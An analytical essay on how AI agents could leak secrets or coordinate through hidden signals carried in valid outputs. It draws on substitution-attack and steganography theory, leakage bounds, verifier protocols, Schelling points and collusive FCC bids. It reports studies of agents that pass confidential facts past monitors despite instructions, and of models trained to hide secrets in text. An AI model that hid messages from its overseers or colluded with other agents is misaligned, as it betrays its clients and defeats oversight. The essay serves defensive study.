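Berndt and Liśkiewicz proved that substitution attacks and steganography are formally equivalent. In the version of steganography they use, an encoder and a decoder share a key. The system is secure if no efficient warden can tell the encoder's documents from innocent ones, and reliable if the decoder recovers the hidden message.

To connect the two, they treat a scheme's normal encrypted messages as the innocent documents, the attacker's key as the key that encoder and decoder share, and the tester who looks for a substituted program as the warden. They prove that an undetectable and reliable substitution attack on a symmetric encryption scheme exists if and only if a secure and reliable steganographic system exists for that scheme's encrypted messages. Researchers can therefore use results from either field to answer questions in the other.

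They also extend the attack beyond encryption to any efficient program that contains a secret and uses randomness to turn inputs into outputs, provided the outputs have enough min-entropy. Min-entropy depends only on the most likely output. If that output has a probability of 1 in 2^k, the min-entropy is k bits. Eight equally likely schedules have three bits of min-entropy, but if the agent publishes schedule 1 half the time, the min-entropy drops to one bit, however many alternatives there are. No undetectable attack exists on a deterministic program that has to behave exactly as specified.

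The theorems limit how much hidden information each output can carry. A program that uses ten bits of randomness can reliably hide at most ten bits in one output. A tighter limit applies to what Berndt and Liśkiewicz call universal attacks, which need no detailed knowledge of how the original program works and include almost all known attacks. In an idealised model of cryptographic functions, such an attack can hide at most a constant times log κ bits per encrypted message, where κ is the security parameter, which here also sets the key length. Doubling the key length therefore raises the limit by only a fixed number of bits.

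The tester in these proofs can choose the secret, the user's key and the message, and can set and read the program's memory between runs. It can therefore change the secret while keeping the key, message and memory fixed, and compare the outputs. The delivery company could test its agent for dependence on the client's file in the same way. This comparison fails against a well-made substitute with enough randomness, because only someone with the attacker's key can see how the outputs depend on the secret.

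### From devices to AI agents

The closest cryptographic counterpart to a policy-compliant agent appears in work on reverse firewalls, intermediaries that alter a machine's messages without holding any of its secrets. In *Message Transmission with Reverse Firewalls*, Dodis, Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz describe a class of corrupted machines that remain "technically legal", meaning that they may depart from their protocol in any way as long as they still do their job. The class includes subliminal channels, substitution attacks and nearly every other kind of corruption earlier researchers had considered. It would also include an agent that always delivers a compliant schedule but picks the one that reveals the warehouse closure.

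How much of the theory applies to such an agent depends on which of the theory's premises the agent meets.

The premise that there are many valid outputs carries over well to AI agents, but the number of outputs matters. Berndt and Liśkiewicz's general result concerns a program with a secret inside it. For the delivery agent, the secret is the client's file, the inputs are the day's parcels, and the output is the schedule. Choosing among eight equally likely schedules takes three random bits, and with r = 3 the limit on the tester's advantage after q trials is q/2^8, or q/256. At 256 trials this limit reaches 1, so the theorem no longer guarantees that a tester will fail, though one still might. An agent that writes a long report or a large program has far more valid outputs, so it comes much closer to meeting the conditions of the proofs.

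**A checker who sees only validity.** An AI agent's operator may also check only whether an action is valid, and may be worse off than the owner of an encryption device. An encrypted message that fails to decrypt is a clear sign of trouble, but AI agents make honest mistakes, so an operator who finds an unlawful schedule will probably correct it and carry on. An agent could then signal through occasional errors as well as through valid choices. Degabriele and colleagues found that the 2014 model omitted this possibility. But operators often see more than the final action. They may have a record of the agent's reasoning, whereas the American monitoring station would have had only a signed bit.

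A signature scheme's specification defines the valid signatures and how the signer chooses among them, usually by drawing a number at random. "Indistinguishable from honest output" therefore has an exact meaning. The delivery company's rulebook lists what makes a schedule acceptable but gives no probabilities, so the observer has no agreed picture of normal behaviour to compare the agent with. This also makes perfect hiding harder for the sender because, as Schroeder de Witt notes, the known methods with perfect secrecy need a receiver who can at least partly model what the sender would normally produce.

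The difference is smaller for text written by a language model. The model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the distribution of normal output is exactly defined. *Steganography Without Modification* (2026) compares this randomness to the random number in a signature and finds that it can support a subliminal channel without anyone replacing the program. An observer could in principle use the same distribution as a baseline, but would need access to the model and all of its input.

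The maker of a backdoored device installs the key before selling it. Training can similarly plant a signalling convention in a language model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites an experiment called TrojanStego, in which specially trained models passed on 32-bit secrets in ordinary-looking text with 87% accuracy. However, the experiment used free text, which offers many more options than a choice among eight schedules.

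An accidental habit, such as the delivery agent's response to the word "northern", involves no key. The proofs that testing fails don't cover this case, because they depend on a key that the tester lacks.

Agents might also agree on a key after deployment. Pandey and colleagues cite a 2026 conference paper on this, *Undetectable conversations between AI agents via pseudorandom noise-resilient key exchange*. If two agents can set up a key during an ordinary conversation, inspecting them beforehand for a planted key is not enough.

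In kleptography, only the maker can read the leaked information, so an owner who finds a backdoor has an obvious suspect. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, if one side in an arms-control agreement built the monitoring equipment, the other would suspect hidden functions. Several proposed protocols therefore had the builder supply multiple devices so that the other side could take some apart.

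An AI agent's behavior depends on the company that trains the model, any company that trains it further, the operator who writes its instructions, and the strangers who write the web pages and emails it reads. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that an agent may leak passwords because it followed instructions in something it read, even if nobody tampered with the model. Taking a copy of the agent apart before deployment would not reveal this cause, since the instructions arrive later. Changing suppliers could remove a backdoor planted by the first developer, but the new agent would still read the same emails and might follow instructions in them.

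## How much information a choice can carry

The number of valid outputs limits how much an AI agent can reveal by choosing among them, as it does for a cryptographic device. The delivery agent's choice among eight schedules can carry at most three bits, whatever convention the agent shares with a receiver. The limit is lower if the agent has to use each schedule as often as an honest agent would. Each further choice increases the total amount of information the agent can send.

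### The ceiling for one choice

Let S be the secret and C the schedule that the agent publishes. The mutual information between them is

I(S; C) = H(C) − H(C | S)

H(C) is the schedule's entropy, and H(C | S) is the uncertainty about the schedule that remains for someone who already knows the secret. Uncertainty is never negative, so the leak I(S; C) cannot exceed H(C). Entropy is greatest when all M options are equally likely, and it then equals log2 M. This gives a ceiling that Pandey and colleagues apply to any output with a limited number of possible values:

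I(S; C) ≤ H(C) ≤ log2 M

For eight schedules, the maximum leak, log2 M, is 3 bits. An agent leaks that much only if it uses all eight equally often and the secret alone determines which one it picks. If it picks at random regardless of the secret, H(C | S) is also 3 bits and the leak is zero. If it picks at random from schedules 5 to 8 when the warehouse is closing and from 1 to 4 otherwise, the leak is 3 − 2 = 1 bit, which is the whole secret. The other two bits of capacity matter only if the file holds other facts to reveal.

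The count must include every outcome a receiver can see. If the agent may also publish nothing, it has nine options and the ceiling rises to 3.17 bits. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) proposes limiting this count from outside the model by passing every message through a fixed filter with at most |D| + 1 possible results. Each message can then leak at most log2(|D| + 1) bits, even if a malicious prompt has taken over the model.

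Mutual information is only one way to measure a leak. A bank may care more about the chance that a thief guesses a PIN on the first try. The log2 M ceiling holds for that measure too, by a result that *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) calls the "miracle" theorem. The theorem covers every way of scoring a receiver's guess, and limits the leak to

log2 of the sum, over all outputs c, of the largest P(c | s) for any secret s

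No probability exceeds 1, so for eight schedules the sum is at most 8 and its base-2 logarithm is at most 3. Seeing one schedule can therefore raise the chance of guessing a random four-digit PIN from 1 in 10,000 to at most 8 in 10,000.

### An agent that has to look normal

If an honest agent favours some schedules over others, and the company would notice a change in the frequencies, a signalling agent has to keep the honest frequencies. This fixes H(C) at the entropy of the honest choice. The probabilities below come from an example about an eight-horse race in *Elements of Information Theory*, the textbook by Thomas Cover and Joy Thomas.

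| Schedule | Honest probability p | log2(1/p) | p × log2(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 3 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 5 to 8 | 1/64 each | 6 | 0.375 in total |

The last column adds up to 2 bits, so an agent that keeps these frequencies can reveal at most 2 bits per evening on average. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar limit for hidden messages in general. If the messages contain more entropy than the outputs that carry them, with the outputs' entropy rounded up to a whole bit, no scheme lets the receiver recover every message without error.

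A sender cannot always reach even this lower limit. Pandey and colleagues consider a secret bit with even odds and an honest sender that uses one message two thirds of the time and another one third. The messages have an entropy of 0.918 bits, but a sender that keeps their frequencies can reveal at most 0.459 bits about the secret. Each value of the secret occurs only half the time, so the more common message has to appear with both values, and a receiver who sees it cannot be sure of the secret.

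A single evening can reveal more than the average. According to *On the Compositionality of Dynamic Leakage* (2019), when the secret fully determines a program's output, one observed output leaks log2(1/p) bits, the quantity in the third column. Schedule 5 would then reveal six bits, twice the three-bit ceiling. If the file could contain any one of 64 equally likely facts, only one of them can lead to schedule 5, which appears one evening in 64, and a receiver who knows how the agent chooses schedules learns which fact it is. One of the four rare schedules appears about one evening in 16, so a company that promises its clients "no more than two bits" should say that this is an average.

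### A hundred evenings

The entropy of a series of choices never exceeds the sum of their separate entropies. Over 100 evenings, the delivery agent can therefore reveal at most 300 bits if it chooses schedules freely, and at most 200 if it keeps to the honest frequencies. For comparison, strong encryption keys are commonly 256 bits long.

The second total can be lower still, because an agent that wants to escape a monitor watching many evenings has to match the probabilities of whole sequences of choices, as well as the frequency of each choice. Pandey and colleagues give the example of two fair message bits that are independent under an honest sender but always equal under another. Each bit looks normal alone, but a monitor that sees both can tell the senders apart. If an honest agent tends to repeat the previous night's choice, its sequences have less than 200 bits of entropy.

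Leaks of less than one bit per use add up. *Covert channel detection using Information Theory* (2011) describes a small system that passes one test for covert channels because every visible result could have come from more than one of the sender's options, so the receiver can never be certain what the sender did. The system still has a capacity of 0.5849 bits per use, or about 58 bits over 100 uses, because good coding can spread a message over many unreliable signals.

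These totals are upper limits and poor predictions of how much an agent will leak. An agent that ignores the client's file leaks nothing, even after 100 evenings. If the only secret is whether one warehouse will close, the agent can leak at most one bit in total, however many schedules it publishes. Leaking close to the limit also requires an efficient code, and Cover and Thomas warn that the theoretically best codes may be impractical to compute. Engineers knew the limits of ordinary communication for decades before they found practical codes that came close to them. Rinberg and colleagues also expect real leaks to be much smaller than their bound.

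*An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018) shows that Shannon capacity can understate a leak because it counts only what the receiver can recover reliably. If a secret bit gets through one time in four and otherwise arrives as a blank, the channel's capacity is 0.25 bits. But a receiver who guesses when the bit is blank will be right 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% without the channel. The paper's measure, which counts this improvement in guessing, puts the leak at 0.32 bits. Capacity suits two partners who are trying to communicate, but the paper's measure is more relevant when a competitor exploits an accidental habit. Neither measure can exceed log2 M bits.

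### Tailor's theorems

An agent sends more than a schedule, and *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (Tailor, 2026) sets out how to account for the rest. In its protocol, an agent submits an "envelope" at each turn, containing its text, metadata, tool calls, timing and other actions. A small checking program admits the envelope to the shared transcript only if it passes every test. The theorems limit what someone who already knows the permitted task information A and the public random numbers R can learn about a secret S from the admitted transcript.

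Two other things may shape the envelope E at turn t. Z is a structured record of what the message will convey, and U is whatever the checker leaves open, such as the exact moment of sending. The main theorem is

I(S; transcript | A, R) ≤ sum over turns of I(S; Z | A, R, earlier envelopes) + sum over turns of L

Here L is a declared limit on what U can leak in that turn. It is the sum of limits for timing, tool calls, the choice of tokens (the words and word fragments that models write) and actions in the environment.

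The proof uses the chain rule of information theory to split the transcript's leak into what each turn adds for someone who has read the earlier ones. A, R, Z and U determine the envelope, so for a reader who already has A and R, the envelope cannot reveal more than Z and U do. The formula keeps the leak through Z and replaces the leak through U with the declared limit L.

The theorem assumes that no message can bypass the checker, that nothing except A, R, Z and U affects an envelope, and that the declared limits are true. A real system is most likely to fail on the last assumption, because the theorem adds up the limits without testing them. Suppose the delivery agent can reveal two bits each evening through its schedule and another two through its choice among four publication times. The correct ceiling for 100 evenings is 400 bits, but if the company declares a limit of zero for timing,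 the formula gives 200. Tailor therefore describes the declared limits as "obligations" and not just bookkeeping.

In Tailor's definition, the system computes Z from A and R alone. If that held exactly, anyone who knew A and R could work out Z, and the first sum would be zero. The sum matters when the agent can still choose between several acceptable versions of Z.

Another theorem bounds the total leak over several turns. If turn t reveals at most b bits about S to someone who has read all the earlier turns, the whole transcript reveals at most the sum of the b's, even if the agents adapt to earlier turns. Each b must be measured for a reader who has seen the earlier turns, as the example with the 2/3 and 1/3 messages shows. One round can reveal at most 0.459 bits about that round's secret, but Pandey and colleagues calculate that two rounds can reveal more than twice as much, 1.099 bits,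 or 1.394 if the sender knows both secrets before sending anything. The single-round figure leaves out what the second message can reveal about the first secret. Tailor's b has to include it, because S stands for everything secret. The entropy ceiling still holds for two rounds, at 2 × 0.918 = 1.84 bits, which is more than either sender can reveal.

Tailor also proves a lower bound for turns in which M valid alternatives, at least two, remain open to choice. It assumes that colluding agents can use the choice to distinguish M equally likely secrets, and that the receiver almost never makes a mistake. The leak is then at least log2 M. It cannot be strictly greater, because log2 M is also the ceiling. If the receiver never errs, the two bounds meet and the leak is exactly log2 M. With an error rate of ε it can be slightly smaller, and a standard inequality that Rinberg and colleagues use in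 one of their proofs gives the corrected form:

leak ≥ log2 M − h(ε) − ε log2(M − 1)

where h(ε) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. For eight schedules, the leak is at least 2.89 bits if the receiver is wrong 1% of the time and at least 2.25 bits if the receiver is wrong 10% of the time.

This lower bound applies to colluders who succeed, and doesn't imply that every agent with eight options leaks three bits. Its assumptions also require the colluders to use all eight schedules about equally often. An agent that has to keep the honest frequencies in the table can't do that, so the two-bit ceiling still applies to it.

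### Counting the valid set

An operator seldom has the numbers needed to calculate either ceiling. The first depends on how many valid actions exist, and the second on how often an honest agent would take each one.

Counting the possible plans is hard even when the rules are exact. *Counting and Reasoning with Plans* (Speck, Hecher and colleagues, 2025) studies problems in which a program must find a sequence of steps from a starting point to a goal. Counting all the plans up to a given length belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists consider harder than finding one plan. The researchers gave their counting program 30 minutes for each of 1,094 standard test problems. It finished 335 when the length limit was the best known bound, and 170 when plans could be 50% longer. Of the 63 logistics problems, which are the closest to the delivery agent's work, it finished 13 at the first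 limit and 3 at the second.

At the shorter limit, the median problem had more than 100 plans and the largest had more than 10^15. At the longer limit, the median was more than a million and the largest more than 10^21. A choice among 10^21 plans can carry at most about 70 bits. These figures cover only the problems whose plans at least one of four programs could count, so they probably leave out many of the problems with the most plans.

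Speck and colleagues also pose the easier question of whether a given step appears in some but not all valid plans. An operator could answer it to find where an agent has a choice without counting every plan.

Most agents work under looser rules than these test problems. A client's request may be met equally well by a plan that uses one van all day and a plan that uses two vans in the morning. A standard format can remove differences in spelling or layout, but as Tailor points out, the choice between the plans remains. Someone has to judge whether each plan is acceptable, and the size of the valid set depends on that judgement.

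Small details of an action can carry more information than the choice that the operator has in mind. The choice of schedule carries three bits, but if the schedule lists ten deliveries and the order of the list doesn't matter, there are 3,628,800 ways to order it, which can carry another 21.8 bits. Tailor's list of such details includes the order of fields in a tool call and alternative names for the same argument. *AgenticOS* adds the length of an output, the interval between calls and whether the agent makes a call at all. The amount of information that timing can carry depends on how precisely the receiver records it. An agent that may publish at any point within an hour has 60 options (5.9 bits) if the receiver records the minute and 3,600 (11.8 bits) if the receiver records the second.

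Listing every valid output is impractical for free text, so the information it can carry has to be estimated in other ways. One way is to count the tokens that a checker would accept at each step and add up the logarithms of those counts, as Rinberg and colleagues do for language-model servers. Another is to estimate how many tokens the model might plausibly produce next. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, call this number the "branching factor" and calculate it from the model's average entropy per token. They found that alignment tuning, the training that makes a model helpful and safe, typically cuts the branching factor by a factor of two to five. At the start of a response, it can fall from 12 to 1.2.

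A branching factor of 1.2 sounds like almost no choice, since it corresponds to only 0.26 bits per token. If it stayed at that level for 200 tokens, though, the text would have about 53 bits of entropy. (The branching factor often falls further as a response goes on, so the actual number may be lower.)

Estimates of this kind can also be too low, which is a security problem because they then understate how much information an agent could hide. The exact entropy of a long text is intractable because the number of possible continuations multiplies with every token. Yang and colleagues note that the simplest sampling method underestimates it, because a limited sample misses many unlikely continuations. Their own method avoids this problem, but their main experiments discard the least likely tokens at each step. This suits a study of ordinary output, but an agent that doesn't have to keep to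 ordinary output could still use those tokens.

### Short and predictable outputs

An agent that says little or behaves predictably can still be unsafe. A short output limits how much information one choice can carry, but even a "yes" or "no" can carry one bit, and the agent may give thousands of answers. The harm a single bit can do depends on what the receiver does with it.

A low limit on how much information the text can carry also doesn't limit what the other parts of the envelope can carry. Tailor warns that an agent sending low-entropy text may still be free to arrange the fields of an accompanying tool call or choose the sending time. In Tailor's view, a task may occasionally leave only one valid way to continue, but real systems rarely stay that way for long.

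Low entropy can also be misleading, because entropy depends on what the person measuring it already knows. Yang and colleagues hold the model's whole prompt fixed. The delivery agent's prompt would include the client's file, which outsiders haven't seen, so this method measures H(C | S), the term that the formula for the leak subtracts. An agent with all its randomness switched off always publishes the same schedule for the same file and parcels, so its entropy by this measure is zero. But if different files lead to different schedules, the schedule's entropy for an outsider can still be up to three bits, all of it information about the file. The relevant entropy is therefore that of an outsider who knows the day's parcels but not the file.

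Pandey and colleagues also note that restricting an agent to a small set of outputs limits the total leak, but does not by itself stop the agent from revealing private facts. A stronger guarantee is possible if the permitted task information almost always determines the output. Suppose a claims agent may answer only "pay" or "refuse". If the policy and the invoice determine the answer, someone who has seen both learns nothing more from the answer. If they leave the decision open, the answer can reveal whether the claimant's medical file mentions a particular illness.

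## How a small signal can coordinate several agents

Limiting how many bits an agent can reveal protects a client only if revealing fewer bits does less harm. This is a fair assumption for much private data, since a thief can do less with one page of a customer list than with the whole list. But the furniture maker wants to keep secret whether its northern warehouse will close, which takes only one bit to reveal, and a competitor who learns it can approach the warehouse's customers before the announcement. Schroeder de Witt argues that capable agents make such cases worse, because they can use their few bits to reveal the most damaging fact.

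### From a limit on bits to a limit on harm

The argument concerns a sender and a receiver that are strategic, meaning that each can reason about what the other knows and will conclude. It has four premises:

1. A channel between them stays open and can carry at least one bit reliably.
2. The private data include a very damaging fact that is only one bit long.
3. The sender can identify that fact and chooses to send it.
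4. The receiver knows, without any message, which fact the signal is about.

If all four hold, a tiny channel can do as much harm as a large one.

Schroeder de Witt expects channels to stay open because AI agents learn their behaviour from data. There is no complete specification of what such an agent should do, so nobody can check the agent against one and certify that no channel is left. The note adds that an operator can't reduce a channel's capacity to zero and still get useful work through it. This claim is too strong for the delivery company, which could let a fixed rule choose among eight equally good schedules and lose nothing. The claim is more plausible for an agent that writes free text.

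Many facts that fit in one bit can do great damage if disclosed. Schroeder de Witt's examples include whether someone has a particular diagnosis, belongs to a protected category or is likely to default on a loan. A lender who learns that an applicant will probably default can reject the application without seeing the rest of the file.

An ordinary billing program that leaks data has nothing that would make it leak a customer's credit score rather than any other part of the record, but a strategic agent can work out that the score matters most and use the whole channel to send it.

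The premise about the receiver's knowledge saves the most bits. Suppose the furniture maker's file contains 64 yes-or-no facts. An agent would need six bits to indicate which fact it meant and one more to give the answer, but a choice among eight schedules can carry only three bits. If the agent and the competitor both already have the warehouse in mind, one bit is enough.

The older limits still hold, but a company that has proved its agent reveals at most three bits an evening can't conclude that the harm will be small. As Schroeder de Witt acknowledges, it was already known that harm doesn't depend only on the number of bits leaked, and researchers who measure leaks already weight them by their value to an attacker. In those researchers' models, the analyst decides in advance what is valuable, but here the agents decide, and they may know something about the client's business that the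 analyst doesn't.

### Focal points

Two parties can settle on the same option without talking if that option stands out to both. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described asking people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two had not agreed on a plan and could not communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. These answers work because people expect others to think of them too, even though they are no better in themselves than the alternatives. Economists now call such an option a focal point, or Schelling point.

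Focal points depend on a shared background. Schelling's respondents lived in Connecticut, and trains from there to New York arrive at Grand Central. People from elsewhere might have picked another landmark. Likewise, a competitor that delivers sofas in the same region may immediately think of the northern warehouse, while a firm across the country may care more about the client's prices.

Schroeder de Witt uses focal points mainly to explain how agents could agree on which fact to reveal. The agents also have to agree on what each choice means. There are 254 ways to divide eight schedules into some that mean "closing" and some that mean "keeping". If none of these stands out, a receiver who knows the signal is about the warehouse still can't read it.

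### Correlated equilibrium

Several receivers who can read the signal can use it to choose what to do together, as well as to learn a fact. Game theory explains how little information this coordination takes.

Suppose two rival delivery firms each use an agent to bid for one of two contracts, a large one in the north and a small one in the south. If both agents bid for the same contract, they push the price down until neither firm makes a profit. If they bid for different contracts, the northern contract yields a profit of 3 and the southern contract a profit of 1. The table gives the first firm's profit and then the second firm's.

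| | Second firm bids north | Second firm bids south |
|---|---|---|
| First firm bids north | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| First firm bids south | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. Here both ways of dividing the contracts are equilibria, but each firm prefers the one in which it gets the north. If the firms can't communicate and treat each other as equals, the best each can do is to bid north at random three times in four. They then collide 62.5% of the time, and each makes an average profit of 0.75.

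Suppose both agents now see the same coin toss, and the first firm takes the north on heads and the second takes it on tails. The firms never bid against each other, and each one's average profit rises to 2. Neither gains by ignoring the coin, because it would then end up bidding against the other. This one-bit signal nearly triples their profits, at the expense of the clients who would have benefited from competition.

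The game theorist Robert Aumann introduced the general idea, correlated equilibrium, in 1974. A mediator draws a combination of actions from a probability distribution P that all players know, and privately recommends to each player its own part. The arrangement is an equilibrium if following the recommendation is always at least as good as departing from it, provided the others follow theirs. For a player with payoff u who receives the recommendation a, this means that for every alternative action a′

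sum over b of P(a, b) × [u(a, b) − u(a′, b)] ≥ 0

where b stands for the recommendations to the other players. In the example, a firm that receives "north" knows that the other has received "south", so obeying yields 3 and disobeying yields 0. For "south" the figures are 1 and 0.

Any event that both agents can see and interpret in the same way can replace the coin, including a schedule on the delivery company's website. The stakes depend little on the number of bits in the signal, because the receivers already have the possible plans and need only learn which one to carry out. Schroeder de Witt takes this point from Aumann and applies it to leaks. A coin toss reveals no secrets, so two firms can use it to divide a market even if every agent keeps its client's files private. In Schroeder de Witt's case, however, the signal depends on a private fact, and the receivers choose the plan that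 exploits it.

### Three conditions tested on the eight schedules

According to Schroeder de Witt, a limit on the number of bits a sender can signal supports a conclusion about harm if at least one of three conditions holds: the sender is not strategic, the sender and receiver lack the shared knowledge to identify the same harmful fact, or the remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact.

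**The sender is not strategic.** Suppose the delivery agent's choice depends on the client's file only through an accidental habit. If the habit is equally likely to concern any of the 64 facts in the file, the chance that it reveals the warehouse closure, the worst outcome, is 1 in 64. But the tests of web-browsing agents showed that accidental leaks aren't spread evenly. The company would also struggle to prove that its agent is not strategic, since a deliberate choice and a habit can produce the same schedules.

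**The parties lack shared knowledge.** If the competitor doesn't know which of the 64 facts the schedule is about, the agent needs to send seven bits. One evening's choice can't carry that many, but the choices from three evenings can carry up to nine. Missing knowledge therefore only delays the leak, unless the parties also lack a convention for the longer message. The company has little control over this condition. It can keep the agent from exchanging messages with outsiders, but it can't keep them from having the same general knowledge of the furniture trade.

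**The capacity is too small.** If closing and keeping the warehouse are equally likely, the fact has an entropy of one bit. Two schedules can carry one bit, so if the company relies only on limiting the number of schedules, it must allow just one to meet this condition. A surprising fact requires an even tighter limit. If outsiders put the chance of a closure at 1 in 100, the entropy is only about 0.08 bits, although the news would be worth more to a competitor because it is unexpected.

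The condition works much better when causing harm requires many bits. If a competitor could profit only from a full customer list that takes 10,000 bits to describe, an agent that revealed three bits an evening would need about nine years to pass it on, so ordinary limits on capacity would work as their designers expect.

However, this condition is too weak a guarantee for one-bit facts. A channel that carries less than one bit can still shift a competitor's odds on the closure to nine to one, which may be enough to act on. Elsewhere in the note, Schroeder de Witt gives a stricter and better standard, that the channel should carry "almost no information" about the harmful fact. The company also has to add up the small leaks from every evening on which the fact stays secret.

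### Coded bids in the spectrum auctions

Bidders in US radio spectrum auctions appear to have coordinated through valid bids in the 1990s. From August 1996 to January 1997, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) auctioned 1,479 licences for mobile phone services in 493 numbered markets. Bidding on all the licences stayed open until a round passed without a new bid. After each round, the FCC published every bid and the bidder's name. A bid could be any whole number of dollars above a minimum, so bidders could choose the last three digits of a large bid at almost no cost.

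In November 1998 the US government sued three firms over their bidding in FCC licence auctions (Department of Justice, *Justice Department Sues Three Firms Over FCC Auction Practices*, 1998). *United States v. Omnipoint Corp* (Department of Justice, 1998) alleges that two firms, Omnipoint and NextWave, had been outbidding each other for a licence in Toledo, Ohio. Omnipoint then bid $513,444 for Lancaster, Pennsylvania, and $67,444 for Salisbury, Maryland, where NextWave held the high bids. Both bids ended in 444, Toledo's market number. NextWave took back those two licences and stopped bidding for Toledo, although the department says it would have paid more. Omnipoint then stopped bidding for Lancaster and Salisbury. All three defendants settled without admitting the allegations, so they were never tested at trial.

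Identifying one of 493 markets takes about nine bits. The offer itself, to leave one market in return for another, required no extra bits because NextWave could infer it from the state of the auction. This is close to what Schroeder de Witt describes, where most of the meaning comes from shared knowledge and the channel carries only a detail. Without that detail, a bid could be ambiguous. The Department of Justice lists several other reasons for a sudden bid, such as a change of strategy, a chance to buy a cheap licence or the need to stay eligible for later rounds.

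Cramton and Schwartz (1999), in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, searched all 23,157 bids for cases in which a bidder seemed to punish a rival in one market for competing in another. They found 37 episodes, and in 23 of them the punishing bids contained market numbers. The bidder got the licence it wanted in about half of the episodes with market numbers (12 of 23) and half of those without (7 of 14).

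Only six of the 153 registered bidders signalled regularly, but they won licences covering about 40% of the spectrum for sale, measured by population. In two of the three frequency blocks they paid $2.52 per person covered, compared with $4.34 for everyone else. Part of that gap came from Sprint, which didn't signal and paid unusually high prices; without Sprint, the others paid $3.58. Cramton and Schwartz compared licences won by signalling with similar licences and estimated a total loss to the government of only $12 million to $18 million, in an auction that raised over $2 billion. They suspect that the larger effect came from the threat of retaliation, which could discourage rivals from bidding at all. They also stress that their evidence is circumstantial and that some of the apparent signals may be coincidences.

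The FCC responded by restricting the amounts bidders could enter. In later auctions, bidders typically chose from a menu of nine acceptable bids for each licence (Bajari and Yeo, 2008, *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions*). This reduced the information a bidder could convey through the amount from about ten bits, with three free digits, to about 3.2 bits, and stopped bidders from putting a market number in a bid.

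Bidders could still choose where to bid. In a 2006 auction under the new rules, Cavalier Wireless bid for a licence in Hawaii on which T-Mobile had held the high bid for dozens of rounds. T-Mobile reclaimed Hawaii and, in the same round, bid for the only time on Columbia, Missouri, where Cavalier held the high bid. Cavalier took Columbia back and never bid on Hawaii again. In 2008 the FCC also hid the bidders' names until the auction ended, so that a firm could no longer easily tell whom to punish. Some firms objected that small bidders needed to see who else was bidding in order to reassure their lenders. Bajari and Yeo conclude that the rule changes limited collusion, but they warn that the licences and the industry also changed between auctions.

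### Signals at the bridge table

In bridge, two partners who can't see each other's cards play against another pair. The rules let partners signal through the cards they play but forbid secret agreements about what the signals mean. A player often has several legal cards that would serve equally well in the current trick, and partners use the choice among them to describe their hands. For example, they might agree that playing a high card and then a low one encourages the partner to continue the suit.

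Law 40 of the game, *Partnership Understandings*, requires each pair to make its agreements available to its opponents. This includes agreements the partners never discussed but reached through playing together. A player may depart from the announced method if the departure surprises the partner as much as the opponents, but repeated departures create a new understanding, which the pair must disclose. Opponents damaged by a failure to disclose are entitled to an adjusted score.

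Bridge players needn't disclose inferences drawn from general bridge knowledge. This exemption covers the focal points that everyone at the table shares, so it doesn't disadvantage the opponents. Knowledge that only the partners have is dangerous, and the rules directly restrict one use of it, the "encrypted signal", in which what a card means depends on information known only to the two defenders. Opponents who know the full method still can't read the signal, just as knowing how a cipher works doesn't reveal the key. ACBL's *Convention Charts* (2025), the rules of North America's main bridge organisation, forbid encrypted signals in events for less experienced players.

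Disclosure suits bridge because it is meant to keep the game fair between the two pairs, and it matters little that everyone can read the signals. It wouldn't help the furniture maker and could hurt it, because if the delivery company published the meaning of each schedule, every competitor could learn about the warehouse. Disclosure also wouldn't have prevented the coded bids, whose meaning was already plain enough that one bidder, High Plains, asked the FCC to disqualify another for using them. An operator might still want to know its agents' conventions so it can remove them. But while bridge players can usually explain what their partner's card meant, agents may not be able to describe a habit they picked up in training.

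### Motives, conventions and better observers

An agent needs a reason to cooperate with the receiver. The bidders had one because both sides of a bargain paid less for their licences, but the delivery agent has no obvious reason to help a competitor. Cramton and Schwartz found that signalling was less effective where competition was stronger. In the third frequency block, which had more competition, signallers paid about the same as other bidders, although they paid roughly 18% less after the researchers adjusted for differences between markets.

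This objection limits the argument but doesn't refute it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that honest messages become coarser when a sender's interests differ from a receiver's, and stop if the difference is too great. But a coarse message can still carry one bit. Agents may also develop a common interest through their work. If the delivery company rewards two agents for a joint result, each has a reason to help the other even when a secrecy rule restricts what they can share. Schroeder de Witt accepts that suitable goals could keep strategic agents safe, and puts more hope in incentives than in better monitoring, but points out that developers struggle to specify goals that reliably exclude harm, especially when a joint goal conflicts with a rule about information.

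Agents that want to coordinate still need a shared convention, and intelligence alone may not provide one. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* describes two countries that delegate a conflict to brilliant strategists. The strategists may still fail to settle on the same equilibrium, leaving the countries at war. Schroeder de Witt notes that training leads agents to one of many possible conventions, partly by chance, and concludes that an outside observer can't predict which. Because training can produce different conventions, it is also harder for separately trained agents to understand each other.

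Agents have more in common when they run on the same model or work together for a long time. Schroeder de Witt cites studies in which language models reliably converged on conventions that stood out, and preliminary work suggesting that independent agents do better when they share materials and interact repeatedly. In 2024, Motwani and colleagues found that frontier models were rapidly improving at the skills that hidden communication requires, and saw early signs of models producing simple hidden messages without being trained to. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that some frontier agents with a shared incentive can learn to pass on a confidential fact, even when they are told to withhold it and a monitor checks each message.

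The source of a convention also affects who can read it. An observer may share the general knowledge behind a focal point, as the FCC did when it recognised its own market numbers. A convention is harder for an observer to read if it comes from experience that only the agents have.

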